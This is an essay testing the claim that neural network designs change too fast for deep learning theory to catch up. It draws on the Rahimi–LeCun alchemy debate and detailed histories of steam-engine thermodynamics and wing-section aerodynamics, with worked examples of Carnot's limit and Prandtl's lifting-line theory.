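# Rapid change in neural network design and the theory of deep learning

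## The claim that deep learning changes too fast for theory

Deep learning is the branch of machine learning that uses neural networks, which are programs whose behavior depends on a large set of adjustable numbers. A computer tunes these numbers by making many small corrections based on examples. Current systems for recognizing images, translating text and holding conversations all rely on deep learning. Deep learning theory is the attempt to explain mathematically why such systems work and to predict how they will behave, and it lags well behind practice. Researchers who expect the gap to close often point to the steam engine and the airplane, which worked before anyone could explain them. One objection is that neural network designs, unlike those of engines and wings, change too quickly for science to catch up.

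### The alchemy dispute of 2017

The comparison drew wide attention in December 2017, when Ali Rahimi, a researcher at Google, said in an award speech that machine learning had become alchemy. The speech was given at the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (then called NIPS), one of the field's main meetings. According to Synced's *LeCun vs Rahimi* (2017), Rahimi granted that alchemists had made real discoveries in metallurgy, glass-making and medicine, much as machine learning had produced programs that beat human Go players. But Rahimi objected that researchers often could not say why their methods worked, and did not want systems that govern health care or influence elections to rest on such methods.

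Yann LeCun, then director of AI research at Facebook, replied the next day in *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, calling the charge insulting and, more importantly, wrong. He wrote that engineering artifacts have almost always come before the theory of them: the telescope before optics, the steam engine before thermodynamics, the airplane before aerodynamics, radio before information theory. He argued that theorists left to themselves study simple phenomena, and take up a complicated one only once it has practical importance. He compared blaming practitioners for the lag to criticizing James Watt, who improved the steam engine, for not being Sadi Carnot, who later gave heat engines a theory. LeCun also thought the complaint was dangerous. For more than ten years the field had neglected neural networks, although they worked, because no theorem guaranteed that their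 training would converge. It had turned to methods that came with proofs, which LeCun compared to looking for lost car keys under a street light because the light is better there.

Six hours later, Rahimi partly conceded the point in *Response to Yann LeCun*, writing that the problem was more one of pedagogy than of theory. Newcomers met whole models working as a unit, with no small building blocks to reason about, and he wanted "simple experiments, simple theorems." *An Addendum to Alchemy* (2017), which Rahimi and Ben Recht posted a few days after the talk, emphasized experiments. By rigor they meant controlled tests like those physicists run, rather than trying things until a benchmark score rises. LeCun doubted that simple theorems specific to neural networks would ever come, since mathematicians have no exact general solution for the motion of three bodies under gravity either.

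LeCun made the historical argument again after the quarrel, in a lecture covered by Harvard Magazine's *Neural-Network Pioneer Yann LeCun on AI and Physics* (2019), with Galileo's telescope as the example. The mathematician Boris Hanin gave a fuller version in Quanta Magazine's *Foundations Built for a General Theory of Neural Networks* (2019). He said that steam engines first pumped water and then pulled trains, and that neural networks had perhaps reached the train stage. Only afterwards did thermodynamics explain engines of every kind and help to make rockets possible.

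Theory eventually explained every technology on LeCun's list. The list therefore shows that the technologies came before their explanations, but it doesn't show what made those explanations possible.

### The moving target

In *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a chapter for a volume on the philosophy of rigor, Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind argues that AI differs from other fields in two ways. First, researchers optimize the same scores they use to judge a system, so they can improve systems without understanding them. Second, AI "produces the very artifacts it studies." Atoms, organisms and planets exist whether or not anyone studies them, but each generation of AI models brings new capabilities and new ways of failing, which add to what a theory has to explain. Explanatory frameworks are therefore "always responding to a moving target."

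Nguyen considers the imbalance a historical accident, specific to the present style of AI research, and does not conclude that theory is hopeless. Earlier approaches, such as programs that followed explicit rules, were much easier to analyze but much less capable.

The contrast with natural science is also weaker than it looks. In *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory*, Roberts and Yaida (2021) point out that thermodynamics grew out of the study of a manufactured object, the steam engine, and they say that physics makes no distinction between natural and artificial phenomena. So the fact that people make neural networks does not by itself put them beyond the reach of theory, though the pace at which people change them might.

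Zachary Lipton, one of the researchers interviewed by Goldblum, Anandkumar and colleagues (2023), in *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning*, made the complaint about pace concrete. Theory, Lipton said, had not yet caught up with the deep learning of 2014, and meanwhile the practices it would need to cover had "shifted dramatically." Put together with LeCun's history, this becomes an argument with three premises and a conclusion:

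1. The steam engine and the wing kept roughly the same design for decades. The histories of steam power and of wing sections, which come next, test this.
2. Theory caught up with them because their designs were stable. The same two histories test this, by looking at what the successful theories depended on.
3. Neural network designs and training methods do not stay stable. The section on what has changed and what has stayed since 2012 tests this.
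4. Therefore theory will not catch up with deep learning in the same way. Six sections test the conclusion directly, each on one body of theory: generalization, the neural tangent kernel, feature-learning limits, convolutional networks, the computational power of transformers, and reasoning models.

The objection depends most on its second premise, which is also the hardest to establish. The premise makes a causal claim, and two things can happen in the same century without one causing the other. If a theory such as Carnot's succeeded because it left out the details of any particular engine, then stable designs were never necessary, and rapid change in neural networks would matter much less than the objection supposes.

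The evidence on the third premise is mixed. In January 2019, Quanta Magazine reported that recurrent networks, which read a sequence one element at a time, seemed to work best for language. Transformers, a different design, have since taken their place. But two researchers in the survey by Goldblum and colleagues described the transformer as settled. Alex Smola noted that manufacturers had built support for it into their chips, which might keep it in place for another five or ten years. Kyunghyun Cho called it the culmination of practices the field had worked out over three decades.

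Defenders of deep learning theory have not always addressed this objection. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) repeat the steam engine and airplane precedents and answer five arguments for skepticism, including that decades of effort have failed and that the systems theorists understand are primitive next to large language models. None of the five concerns the speed of change. *Quick Paper Review*, a skeptical response, does not press the point either. Its doubts are that engineers have found little use for the theory and that the theory's aims have become modest.

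### Networks, training and architecture

Whether neural networks are unstable depends on which part of them one watches, so the parts need some explanation.

A neural network computes a function using many small units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the products, and passes the sum through a simple fixed function, such as one that returns the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. Neurons that operate in parallel form a layer, and a deep network has several layers in sequence, each taking the previous layer's outputs as its inputs. The weights, together with a firing threshold for each neuron, are the network's parameters. Roberts and Yaida write the network as f(x; θ), where x is the input (the pixels of a photograph, say) and θ stands for all the parameters. By 2021, when they were writing, the largest networks had more than 100 billion parameters.

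Training begins from random parameters, which give useless outputs. A loss function L(θ) measures how far the network's outputs on a set of examples fall short of what its builders want. The gradient of the loss, written ∇L(θ), gives for each parameter the rate at which the loss rises as that parameter increases. Gradient descent moves every parameter a short way in the opposite direction, then computes the gradient afresh and repeats:

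θ(t+1) = θ(t) − η ∇L(θ(t))

Here t counts the steps and η is the learning rate, which scales the size of each step. For example, a model with a single parameter θ might have the loss (θ − 3)², which is lowest at θ = 3. At θ = 0 the gradient is −6, so a learning rate of 0.1 moves the parameter to 0.6. The next step moves it to 1.08, and later steps bring it closer to 3. With a learning rate above 1, each step would overshoot 3 by more than the last, and the parameter would never converge. In practice, training usually estimates the gradient at each step from a small random batch of examples, which is called stochastic gradient descent. The purpose of lowering the loss on the training examples is generalization, which is good performance on examples that training did not use.

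Anyone who runs this procedure can record every parameter and every gradient, which Simon and colleagues count as a great advantage over other sciences. The difficulty, as Roberts and Yaida describe it, is that the rules for each component, though fully known, do not by themselves explain why the trained network computes one function and not another.

Simon and colleagues divide a deep learning system into four parts: the architecture, the data, the task and the learning rule. The architecture is the fixed plan of which operations the network applies and how they are connected. The training regime consists of the data, the objective that defines the task, the update rule and the number of passes over the data. A convolutional network applies the same small filter at every position of an image, while a transformer lets every position in a sequence draw information from other positions through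 an operation called attention. An engineer can train both architectures on the same photographs with the same update rule. An engineer can also keep one transformer and change the regime, first training it to predict the next word of web text and later rewarding it for correct answers to mathematics problems.

Observers disagree about whether new architectures have mattered more than changes in scale and training. In the survey by Goldblum and colleagues, Lipton thought people had overstated the role of architectures. He suggested that a similarly massive effort on something closer to a recurrent network might have achieved comparable results, and that the more important changes were in computing power, web-scale data and new training routines. If Lipton is right, a list of architectures would miss most of the change that theorists have to cope with.

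Theorists also cannot always study architectures and optimizers separately. *An Addendum to Alchemy* points out that practitioners adjust an architecture until gradient descent can train it. On such a network, an optimizer that lowers the training error faster can do worse on new examples. An explanation of why an optimizer works may therefore no longer hold when someone changes only the architecture.

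### Four ways a theory can age

A theory explains the behavior of some class of systems, but nobody has managed to define that class for deep learning as a whole. Preetum Nakkiran, another researcher in the survey by Goldblum and colleagues, explained why this is hard. If the class includes every possible architecture, it includes networks that can simulate any computer, and the theory would have to cover all of computational learning. If theorists list only the architectures in common use, they get a theory of transformers, for example, rather than a theory of deep learning. They would need a definition of reasonable architectures that also covers designs that have not yet succeeded.

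A theory with a narrow target is plainly more exposed to a change in practice than one with a broad target. But theories also age in different ways:

- Its predictions fail. Taken at face value, the complexity measures of classical learning theory implied that a network with even 100,000 parameters would be useless on new data, yet, as *the paper that killed deep learning theory* recounts, networks with tens of millions were soon solving problems that had defeated other methods.
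- Its assumptions stop holding. Classical learning theory supposes that all examples come from a single distribution of data, whereas developers by 2023 were, in Lipton's description, fitting different components of a model to data from several populations with many objectives.
- Its question stops mattering. The earliest theorists of machine learning wanted to know which functions a simple model could represent, and by the account of Simon and colleagues the focus moved to when learning from limited data generalizes, once simple learners had begun to succeed in practice.
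- It stays true of a system nobody uses. A theorem of 1989 established that a network with a single layer and unlimited neurons can represent essentially any function, which Quanta Magazine judged "not so useful" because such networks are almost impossible to train.

Of these, a failed prediction does the most damage to a theory but gives the objection the least support. Classical learning theory applied to any class of models, including deep networks, so changes in design did not cause its failure. Its bounds are theorems and remain true, but they failed when people read them as forecasts. The objection needs cases in which a theory described its systems well and then no longer applied because engineers had switched to something else.

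A theory of a system that is no longer used may still have some value. *Looking for car keys under the streetlight*, a 2018 post on the blog Windows on Theory, took up LeCun's joke and defended searching under the lamp. Someone who wants to understand the terrain rather than find the keys can sensibly start where the light is best and then extend the lit area. This defense works as long as what theorists learn about the simple case carries over to the systems engineers build next.

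## Steam engines and thermodynamics, 1712 to 1859

A steam engine burns fuel to boil water and uses the steam to move a piston, a disk that slides inside a cylinder. LeCun's precedent of Watt and Carnot comes from a period when engineers changed almost every part of the engine, but some designs stayed in use for decades. Whether engine design was stable therefore depends on which engines one counts.

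### From Newcomen to the Cornish engines

Thomas Newcomen's engine, at work by 1712, used air pressure rather than steam pressure to drive its piston. *Historical Development in the Thought of Thermal Science* (Yamamoto, 2018) describes how it ran. Steam at about atmospheric pressure filled the cylinder while the weight of a pump rod, hanging from the far end of a rocking beam, pulled the piston up. A spray of cold water then condensed the steam, leaving a partial vacuum, and the air pushed the piston down, which raised the pump rod. People who worked with the engine thought of steam mainly as a way to make a vacuum. John Smeaton later changed the shape and size of the boiler and cylinder, but the basic design lasted about half a century.

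James Watt found the main defect of Newcomen's engine in 1763, when he repaired a model of it at the University of Glasgow. He calculated that the boiler supplied about five times as much steam as the cylinder could hold, because most of the steam went to reheating cylinder walls that cold water had just chilled. In 1769 he patented a separate condenser, a second vessel that stayed cold while the cylinder stayed hot. He also used steam instead of the open air to push the piston. Yamamoto quotes an estimate that Watt's engine burned almost 75 percent less fuel than Newcomen's.

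In 1782 Watt patented an engine in which steam drove the piston in both directions. The patent also covered what he called the expansive principle, which was to shut off the steam partway through a stroke and let the steam already in the cylinder keep expanding and pushing the piston. Watt calculated that if the steam was shut off a quarter of the way through, a quarter of the steam would do more than half the work of a full cylinder. Expansion helps mainly at high pressure, however, and Watt kept to low pressure. Others began using high-pressure steam around the time his condenser patent expired in 1800.

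| Engine | What drives the piston | Where the steam gives up its heat |
|---|---|---|
| Newcomen, by 1712 | The atmosphere, against a vacuum | Inside the cylinder |
| Watt, 1769 | Low-pressure steam, against a vacuum | A separate condenser |
| Trevithick, 1802 | High-pressure steam | The open air |
| Woolf, 1804 | High-pressure steam, expanding through two cylinders | A separate condenser |
| Cornish pumping engine, from the 1810s | High-pressure steam, usually expanding in one cylinder | A separate condenser |

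The largest recorded savings came in Cornwall, where deep tin and copper mines needed constant pumping and coal had to come by sea from Wales. In 1811, mine owners there began paying for a monthly bulletin, *Lean's Engine Reporter*, which listed the design and performance of each engine. It measured performance as duty, the number of pounds of water an engine could raise one foot per bushel of coal. In *Data for engineering design*, Nuvolari charts duty from 1769 to 1895 and finds a steep rise from about 1811 to 1846, followed by diminishing returns. When the East London Waterworks tested a Cornish engine against one of Watt's type in the late 1830s, the Cornish engine's duty was 90.8 million and the other's was 40.0 million.

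Cornish engineers achieved this without a theory. Nuvolari explains that no accepted principle could account for the advantage of high-pressure steam, so engineers compared the published results, copied what had worked and made small changes. Few of them took out patents. They used the *Reporter* much as builders of neural networks use benchmark scores.

The engine hardly changed elsewhere in Britain. Nuvolari and Verspagen, in *Technical choice, innovation, and British steam engineering, 1800-50*, describe the high-pressure expansive engine as a watershed, but one that was little used in other regions such as Lancashire, where Watt's low-pressure design remained the usual choice until at least the late 1840s. The objection's first premise, that the engine kept roughly the same design for decades, is therefore fairly accurate for Lancashire cotton mills but not for Cornish mines.

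### Carnot's argument

Sadi Carnot, a French army officer with an engineering education, published *Reflections on the Motive Power of Fire* in 1824, in the middle of the steep rise in Cornish duty. He thought attempts to improve the steam engine still proceeded almost by chance. He asked whether there was a limit to the work that a given quantity of heat could produce, and whether that limit depended on the working substance, such as steam, air or alcohol vapor. To answer, he wrote, one had to consider the production of motion by heat "independently of any mechanism or any particular agent." He wanted principles that would hold for every imaginable heat engine, meaning any machine driven by heat.

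Carnot began by observing that in every steam engine, heat passes from the furnace to the steam, and then to the condenser or the open air. Like most physicists of his time, he treated heat as an indestructible fluid called caloric. He therefore supposed that all the heat that entered an engine came out again. He thought the engine got its power from heat falling from a hot body to a cold one, as a waterwheel gets power from falling water, so it could not run without a colder body for the heat to flow into.

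Carnot then asked how an engine could waste this power. Whenever a hot body touches a colder one, heat crosses between them without moving anything. The best possible engine would never bring together bodies of noticeably different temperatures, and its working substance would warm or cool only through a change in volume. Carnot imagined air in a cylinder going through four stages:

1. The air expands while it touches the hot body, which supplies heat and keeps the air's temperature constant.
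2. The air expands further with nothing touching it, and cools to the temperature of the cold body.
3. The piston compresses the air while it touches the cold body, which carries heat away.
4. The piston compresses the air further with nothing touching it, until it is as hot as the hot body again.

The air pushes harder on the piston while expanding than while being compressed, so each cycle yields some work. Every stage could also run backward, in which case the engine would consume the same amount of work and carry the same amount of heat from the cold body to the hot one.

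A perfectly reversible engine cannot exist. Norton (2021), in *How Analogy Helped Create the New Science of Thermodynamics*, calls the idea internally contradictory because it requires heat to flow between bodies at exactly the same temperature. Heat does not flow between such bodies, so the engine would never move. Carnot saw part of the difficulty. He argued that the temperature difference could be as small as one liked, so ignoring it did not weaken the argument.

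The reversible engine establishes the limit. Suppose it produces 10 units of work when 100 units of heat fall from the hot body to the cold one, and a better engine gets 12 units of work from the same heat. Ten of those 12 units could run the reversible engine backward, carrying all 100 units of heat back to the hot body. Everything would then be as it was at the start, except for 2 leftover units of work. The two engines could repeat this forever and create unlimited work from nothing. Carnot considered such perpetual motion contrary to the laws of mechanics, so the better engine cannot exist.

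The same reasoning applies to two reversible engines that use different substances. If the air engine produced more work than the steam engine from the same heat, it could drive the steam engine backward and still have work left over. That is impossible, so the two must produce equal work, and the limit can depend only on the temperatures of the hot and cold bodies.

Carnot tested this conclusion with the measurements he had. For 1,000 units of heat falling from 1 °C to 0 °C, he calculated 1.395 units of work from air and 1.290 from steam. He judged the difference, about one part in 13, to be within the errors of his data, though he warned that the underlying theory of heat needed new experiments. A later English edition, Carnot and Kelvin's *Reflections on the motive power of heat*, contains the whole calculation.

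Carnot concluded that the working substance should start as hot as possible, end as cold as possible, and cool by expanding. This explained the advantage of high-pressure engines, because steam at higher pressure is hotter. He noted that even an engine at six atmospheres used a temperature fall of only 120 degrees, from about 160 °C to 40 °C, when burning coal could supply a fall of 1,000 degrees or more. He roughly estimated that the best Cornish engines, which then had a duty of 65 million, obtained a twentieth of the work their coal could in principle provide.

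### Carnot and his contemporaries

Norton compares Carnot's book with Thomas Tredgold's *The Steam Engine* (1827), long the standard work in English and an example of how others approached the subject. Tredgold went through the engine one component at a time. He tabulated the heat needed to vaporize water, alcohol, ether, turpentine and other liquids, and concluded that water was best. He also advised on the size of steam passages. A wider passage preserved more of the steam's pressure, but the steam moved more slowly and cooled. Other sections covered furnaces, boilers and devices for getting work out of the steam.

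Tredgold's advice was probably more useful than Carnot's book to someone building an engine in 1827. But it was specific to the parts it described, and he had no general account of what all heat engines could achieve. The two approaches differed sharply on the choice of liquid. Carnot agreed that water was convenient, but his argument implied that no vapor could raise the limit on what an engine could achieve, and he dismissed as imaginary the extra power that others expected from alcohol.

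Norton traces Sadi Carnot's ambition to find a general theory of such complicated machines to his father, Lazare, who in 1783 had published a theory of machines in general, including levers, pulleys and waterwheels. Lazare argued that any such machine transmits power best when its parts meet without shocks, and he gave a special role to motions that could run equally well in reverse. Sadi's rule against contact between bodies at different temperatures closely resembles his father's rule against shocks. Norton admits that nobody can know whether Sadi would have attempted his theory without this example. If Norton is right, an important source of thermodynamics was a theory about other machines, which did not depend on how long any steam engine had kept its design.

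In 1838, as Nuvolari recounts, an engineer named G. H. Palmer used the caloric theory to calculate that no steam engine could exceed a duty of 44 million. He concluded that the much higher Cornish figures must break the laws of nature. Carnot had also relied on caloric, but in 1824 he accepted a Cornish figure of 65 million and placed the limit far above it.

### From caloric to the laws of thermodynamics

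For two decades hardly anyone used Carnot's theory. The Paris Academy of Sciences received the book in June 1824 and heard a favorable report on it, but Yamamoto finds almost no trace of it in the French science that followed. The engineer Émile Clapeyron restated the argument in graphs and equations in 1834, but his own course on steam engines ten years later did not use Carnot's ideas. William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, learned of the theory from Clapeyron's paper and asked for the original in every Paris bookshop he could think of. He did not see a copy until the end of 1848.

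By then the theory was in trouble because of experiments, not any new engine. James Joule had shown that friction and moving electrical conductors generate heat, which would be impossible if heat were an indestructible fluid. In an 1849 paper on Carnot's theory, Thomson conceded that Joule's discoveries seemed to overturn the usual view of heat, but he kept Carnot's assumption as the most probable basis then available.

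Rudolf Clausius resolved the conflict in 1850 by proposing that an engine converts part of the heat it receives into work and passes only the rest to the cold body. Carnot's proof then needs another premise, as the earlier example shows if one measures heat and work in the same units. The supposedly better engine takes 100 units of heat, turns 12 into work and discharges 88. The reversed engine draws 90 units from the cold body, adds 10 units of work and delivers 100 to the hot body. The pair still produces 2 units of surplus work, but the cold body has now lost 2 units of heat, so energy is conserved and the work has not come from nothing.

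To rule out such a machine, Clausius and Thomson needed what became the second law of thermodynamics. Under one form of this law, no engine working in a repeating cycle can turn heat into work without discharging some of the heat to a colder body. The pair of engines would violate the law because its only net effect would be to turn heat from the cold body into work. Carnot's conclusion therefore still held, even though the theory of heat he had based it on had been abandoned.

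Carnot was right about what the limit depended on, but he overestimated its size. He estimated that a kilogram of carbon could yield at most 3,920 units of work, each equal to lifting a cubic meter of water by one meter. By the modern conversion between heat and work, the 7,000 units of heat he assumed for that kilogram equal only about 2,990 of his units of work, so his limit exceeded all the energy in the fuel.

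The usual formula for the limit also came later than 1824. It requires a temperature scale that starts from absolute zero, about −273 °C, and Thomson worked out such a scale between 1852 and 1854. With both temperatures on that scale, the largest fraction of heat that an engine can convert into work is

maximum efficiency = 1 − T_c/T_h

where T_h is the temperature at which heat enters and T_c the temperature at which it leaves. Carnot could not have written this. He believed that no heat was converted at all, and he said plainly that he lacked the data to determine how motive power varied with temperature.

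If an engine's condenser is at 40 °C, or 313 kelvins (degrees above absolute zero), and its boiler is at 100 °C, or 373 kelvins, the limit on its efficiency is 1 − 313/373, about 16 percent. Raising the boiler to 150 °C, or 423 kelvins, lifts the limit to 1 − 313/423, about 26 percent. High pressure mattered because water boils at 150 °C only under several atmospheres.

The formula accounts for only part of the Cornish advantage. Raising the limit from 16 to 26 percent multiplies it by about 1.6, but the Cornish engine in the London trial had more than twice the duty of its rival. The rest had to come from wasting less, for example by using the steam's expansion more fully or by insulating hot parts, as the Cornish engineer Samuel Grose did from 1826.

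### When the theory began to guide design

Thermodynamics did not contribute to the gains that *Lean's Engine Reporter* recorded. The steep rise in duty ended around 1846, before Thomson had seen Carnot's book.

Thomson first put the theory to practical use by grading existing engines. He compared the work each one did with that of a perfect engine, assuming a boiler at 140 °C and a condenser at 30 °C. An engine at the Fowey Consols mine reached 57.5 percent of the ideal in an exceptional trial reported in 1845. Good Cornish engines averaged about 25 percent, and common engines elsewhere reached 8.6 percent. These scores are much higher than Carnot's figure of one twentieth, partly because Thomson left out the large drop in temperature between the burning coal and the boiler. His ideal still rested on caloric, which made it nearly a fifth too high. Even so, engineers could now see how much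 room for improvement a given engine had, which its duty alone could not show.

The first engine designed using thermodynamics is hard to date, but it is very unlikely to be earlier than the 1850s. Baracca (2023) argues in *Technological Breakthroughs, Energy, and Efficiency* that technical innovation came before science in the first phase of industrialization and that this order reversed in the second half of the nineteenth century. William Rankine, who taught engineering at Glasgow and had helped to found thermodynamics, explained the theory for engineers in his *Manual of the Steam Engine and Other Prime Movers* in 1859. That was 35 years after Carnot's book and nearly a century and a half after Newcomen's engine.

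### Stable designs or a general theory

One explanation for the theory's eventual success is that the steam engine changed slowly enough for theory to catch up. Watt's low-pressure engine was still the standard in Lancashire more than 60 years after he patented the double-acting version, and engines kept using boilers, cylinders and pistons throughout the period. If heat engines had disappeared in the 1830s, Thomson might have had little reason to look for a neglected book about them.

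Yamamoto also credits Watt's design with contributing directly to the theory. Newcomen's engine heated and cooled the same cylinder. After Watt separated the two operations, an observer could easily identify a hot part, a cold part and a substance that carried heat between them, and Carnot reasoned about these three things. Because a new design helped Carnot, this example supports the view that designs matter to theory, but not the view that they have to stop changing.

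The evidence seems stronger for the other explanation, that the theory was general enough to survive changes in design. Between 1824 and 1840 the duty of the best working Cornish engines rose from 65 million to 98 million, and Carnot's reasoning applied to both the earlier and later engines. It also covered Trevithick's engines, which had no condenser, because the open air did the same job. The theory's one major revision before 1859 followed from experiments on the nature of heat. Tredgold wrote about the same generation of engines as Carnot, so the stability of the engines cannot explain why only Carnot produced a general theory.

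Carnot could also reason about machines that were not yet practical. He considered engines that would burn fuel inside compressed air, and suggested that the hot air leaving them might heat a steam boiler. Combined-cycle power stations now work in much this way, with a gas turbine in place of his air engine.

The steam engine therefore only weakly supports the objection's second premise, that theory caught up because designs were stable. Engines did have to share one feature, taking in heat at one temperature and giving some up at a lower one. Carnot found that this feature was enough to determine a quantity that engineers cared about. A theory of deep learning could likewise survive rapid changes in architecture if networks share a feature that determines something equally useful, but the history of steam doesn't show that they do.

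The generality of Carnot's theorem also limited its practical use. The theorem sets a maximum efficiency but gives few instructions for approaching it, and an engine that came very close would run so slowly that it delivered almost no power. Carnot himself warned that fuel economy should often give way to safety, strength, durability and the cost of installation. Engineers still had to consult Tredgold to find out how wide to make a steam passage.

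## Wing sections and the theory of lift

The airplane is also on LeCun's list of inventions that came before their theory. Engineers changed their preferred wing section several times in the first 70 years of flight, so the wing is a harder test of the objection's first premise than the steam engine. A wing section, or airfoil, is the shape of a slice through the wing from front to back. Its chord is the straight line from the front edge to the back edge, and its camber is how far the section arches away from that line. The angle of attack is the angle between the chord and the oncoming air.

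### Five kinds of wing section

The Wright brothers shaped the wings of their 1903 airplane using a small wind tunnel, a channel in which a fan blows air past a model. Laboratories around the world soon built their own tunnels, which *From the Wright Bicycle Shop to the Langley Full-Scale Tunnel* counts as part of the brothers' legacy. By 1914, according to the U.S. Naval Institute's *Aeroplane Design*, engineers accepted that they could design an airplane from tests on scale models. The wings of this period were thin and curved. Pilots steered many early airplanes by twisting the wings with wires, and HistoryNet notes that thin wings were easier to twist.

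Thick wing sections came into use during the First World War. By 1917 the physicist Ludwig Prandtl had a wind tunnel at Göttingen in Germany that could test sections at realistic sizes and speeds. According to the magazine *Flying*, he found that thick sections with rounded front edges reached higher angles of attack before they stalled, which happens when the air breaks away from the upper surface and the lift falls. They also lacked the extra drag that people had expected. Anthony Fokker used thick wings on his fighters for the German air force. Smithsonian Magazine's *What the Red Baron Never Knew* describes how Fokker's triplane could point its nose steeply upward because its wings still produced lift at angles where the thin wings of Allied fighters had stalled.

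In 1933 the National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics (NACA), the American agency that later became NASA, published measurements of 78 related wing sections. Builders used the sections widely. One, the NACA 2412, was still used on light airplanes more than half a century later, according to the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission.

Around 1940 the NACA introduced laminar-flow sections. They were thickest farther back, which was supposed to keep the air moving in smooth layers over more of the wing and so reduce friction. The best-known airplane to use one was the P-51 Mustang fighter. *Airfoil Primer*, by the software vendor DreeseCode, says that production wings had little laminar flow because rivets, uneven sheet metal and dead insects disturbed the air. James Hansen's *Engineer in Charge*, NASA's 1987 history of its Langley laboratory, also asks whether the practical achievement was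 "a reality or a myth."

Supercritical sections followed in the 1960s. They have a flatter upper surface, which weakens the shock waves that form over a wing flying near the speed of sound. A NASA history of high-speed airfoils dates this work to 1957–1978.

The first premise, that the design stayed roughly the same for decades, is therefore true of a few wing sections but not of the best practice of the time.

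### How small wind tunnels misled designers

Early designers preferred thin wings partly because their tests favored them. The tests went wrong because air flows differently around small, slow objects. Engineers compare flows with the Reynolds number,

Re = ρVc/μ

where ρ is the density of the air, V its speed, c the chord and μ the viscosity, which measures the air's internal friction. A low Reynolds number means that friction has a relatively large effect. A model with a three-inch chord in a wind of 30 miles per hour has a Reynolds number of about 70,000. A wing with a five-foot chord at 100 miles per hour has one of about 4.7 million.

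Thin models did perform better at the scale of the tests. *Wind tunnel tests of wings at Reynolds numbers below 70 000* (Laitone, 1997) compared a conventional section, 12 percent as thick as its chord, with thin flat and curved plates, and found that a thin plate with 5 percent camber was best throughout that range. The early experimenters mistakenly assumed that the ranking would be the same for a full-size wing. According to Smithsonian Magazine, both sides in the war put much effort into finding the best camber for a thin airfoil, when a thick, well-rounded front edge mattered more. Results from different laboratories were also hard to reconcile, according to a USC history of wind tunnels.

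In 1921 Max Munk, a former assistant of Prandtl's who had moved to the NACA, proposed testing small models at high Reynolds numbers by compressing the air in a sealed tunnel. At 20 times normal pressure the air is about 20 times as dense, so the Reynolds number also rises about twentyfold. Langley had such a tunnel running two years later.

The engineer Eastman Jacobs used it to test six propeller sections of different thickness at Reynolds numbers of about 170,000 and 3.5 million. He measured their lift coefficients, where

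lift coefficient = lift / (½ρV² × wing area)

so that wings of different sizes and speeds can be compared. As Jacobs reported in *Characteristics of Propeller Sections Tested in the Variable Density Wind Tunnel*, the thinnest section, at 4 percent of the chord, reached a maximum of 0.93 at both scales. The 12 percent section improved from 1.34 to 1.49. The two thickest sections, at 16 and 20 percent, did worse at the larger scale, so thicker was not always better.

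### Circulation

In *The Enigma of the Aerofoil*, a review of David Bloor's 2011 book of the same name, Starr explains lift by circulation. He rejects the explanation common in popular accounts, that the curved top of the wing makes the air above travel faster. A flat plate held at an angle also produces lift, so curvature can't be essential.

Circulation, written Γ, is a sum taken around a closed loop that surrounds the wing section. Each short step along the loop contributes its length multiplied by the speed of the air in the direction of the step. In a uniform wind the sum is zero, because the forward and backward parts cancel. Around a lifting wing the air moves faster above than below, so they do not cancel. The sum can be nonzero without any particle of air travelling all the way around the wing.

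Martin Kutta in Germany and Nikolai Joukowski in Russia showed between 1902 and 1906 that circulation determines lift. The Kutta-Joukowski theorem is

lift per unit of span = ρVΓ

where the span is the distance from one wingtip to the other. The theorem applies to an ideal fluid, which has no friction, and by itself it does not fix Γ. Kutta and Joukowski chose the one value for which the air leaves the sharp back edge smoothly. For a flat plate at angle of attack α this gives Γ = πcV sin α. Putting that into the theorem and dividing by ½ρV²c gives

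C_L = 2π sin α

where C_L is the lift coefficient. For small angles in radians, sin α is almost equal to α, so C_L is about 2πα.

Thin-airfoil theory, which Munk developed in the early 1920s, extends this result to curved sections. It replaces the section with its mean line, the curve halfway between the upper and lower surfaces, and measures the angle from α₀, the angle at which the section has no lift:

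C_L = 2π(α − α₀)

The shape of the mean line determines α₀, and the thickness drops out. In one presentation, Munk derived his results from kinetic energy and momentum because every engineer knew these ideas, and he left vortices to papers for mathematicians.

The origin of a wing's circulation was a puzzle, because Lord Kelvin had proved that circulation in a frictionless fluid cannot change, and a wing at rest has none. Prandtl explained it in *Applications of Modern Hydrodynamics to Aeronautics*, which he wrote at the NACA's request. When a wing starts to move, air flows rapidly around its sharp back edge and rolls up into a vortex, which the wing leaves behind. The wing keeps an equal and opposite circulation, so the total is still zero.

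In 1914 Prandtl's assistant Albert Betz tested the theory on a hollow sheet-metal model of a wing section whose flow could be calculated exactly with Joukowski's method. The measured pressures agreed well with the calculated ones, although the real circulation was always slightly smaller than the theory predicted. The theory also predicted no drag, and Betz measured very little at moderate angles but noticeably more at larger or smaller ones.

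### Lifting-line theory

The results so far assume an infinitely long wing. On a real wing, air escapes around the tips from the high pressure below to the low pressure above, and vortices trail behind. These vortices push the air near the wing downward, so the wing meets the air at a smaller angle than it would without them, and its lift points slightly backward. The backward part of the lift is called induced drag, and it exists even without friction.

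Prandtl's lifting-line theory calculates these effects by replacing the wing with a single line. The circulation can vary along this line, and wherever it changes, a vortex trails behind. If the lift along the span follows the shape of half an ellipse, the downward flow is the same all along the wing. Prandtl's group proved that this distribution produces the least induced drag for a given lift, span and speed.

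The other important quantity is the aspect ratio A, the square of the span divided by the area of the wing. Long, narrow wings have a high aspect ratio. With an elliptical distribution of lift, the downward flow reduces the angle of attack by C_L/(πA), so the lift coefficient becomes

C_L = 2π(α − α₀ − C_L/(πA)) = 2π(α − α₀)/(1 + 2/A)

Suppose a wing is tilted 4 degrees, or 0.0698 radians, above its angle of zero lift. Thin-airfoil theory gives a lift coefficient of 2π × 0.0698, about 0.44. An elliptical wing with an aspect ratio A of 6 has a lift coefficient C_L of only 0.44/(1 + 2/6), about 0.33, because the downward flow reduces the effective angle by 1 degree. Its induced drag coefficient is C_L²/(πA), about 0.006.

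Prandtl's laboratory tested the theory on seven wings with aspect ratios from 1 to 7. The researchers used his formulas to convert all the measurements to an aspect ratio of 5 and found practically no differences among the wings, except for the two shortest. Prandtl had expected the formulas to fail for those two, because they treat a wing as a line and a nearly square wing does not resemble one. Designers could now use a test of one wing to predict the lift and drag of wings with other proportions. The theory also explained why many early airplanes could fly only near the ground. The ground reduces the downward flow, and with it the induced drag, and their weak engines could not overcome the greater drag higher up.

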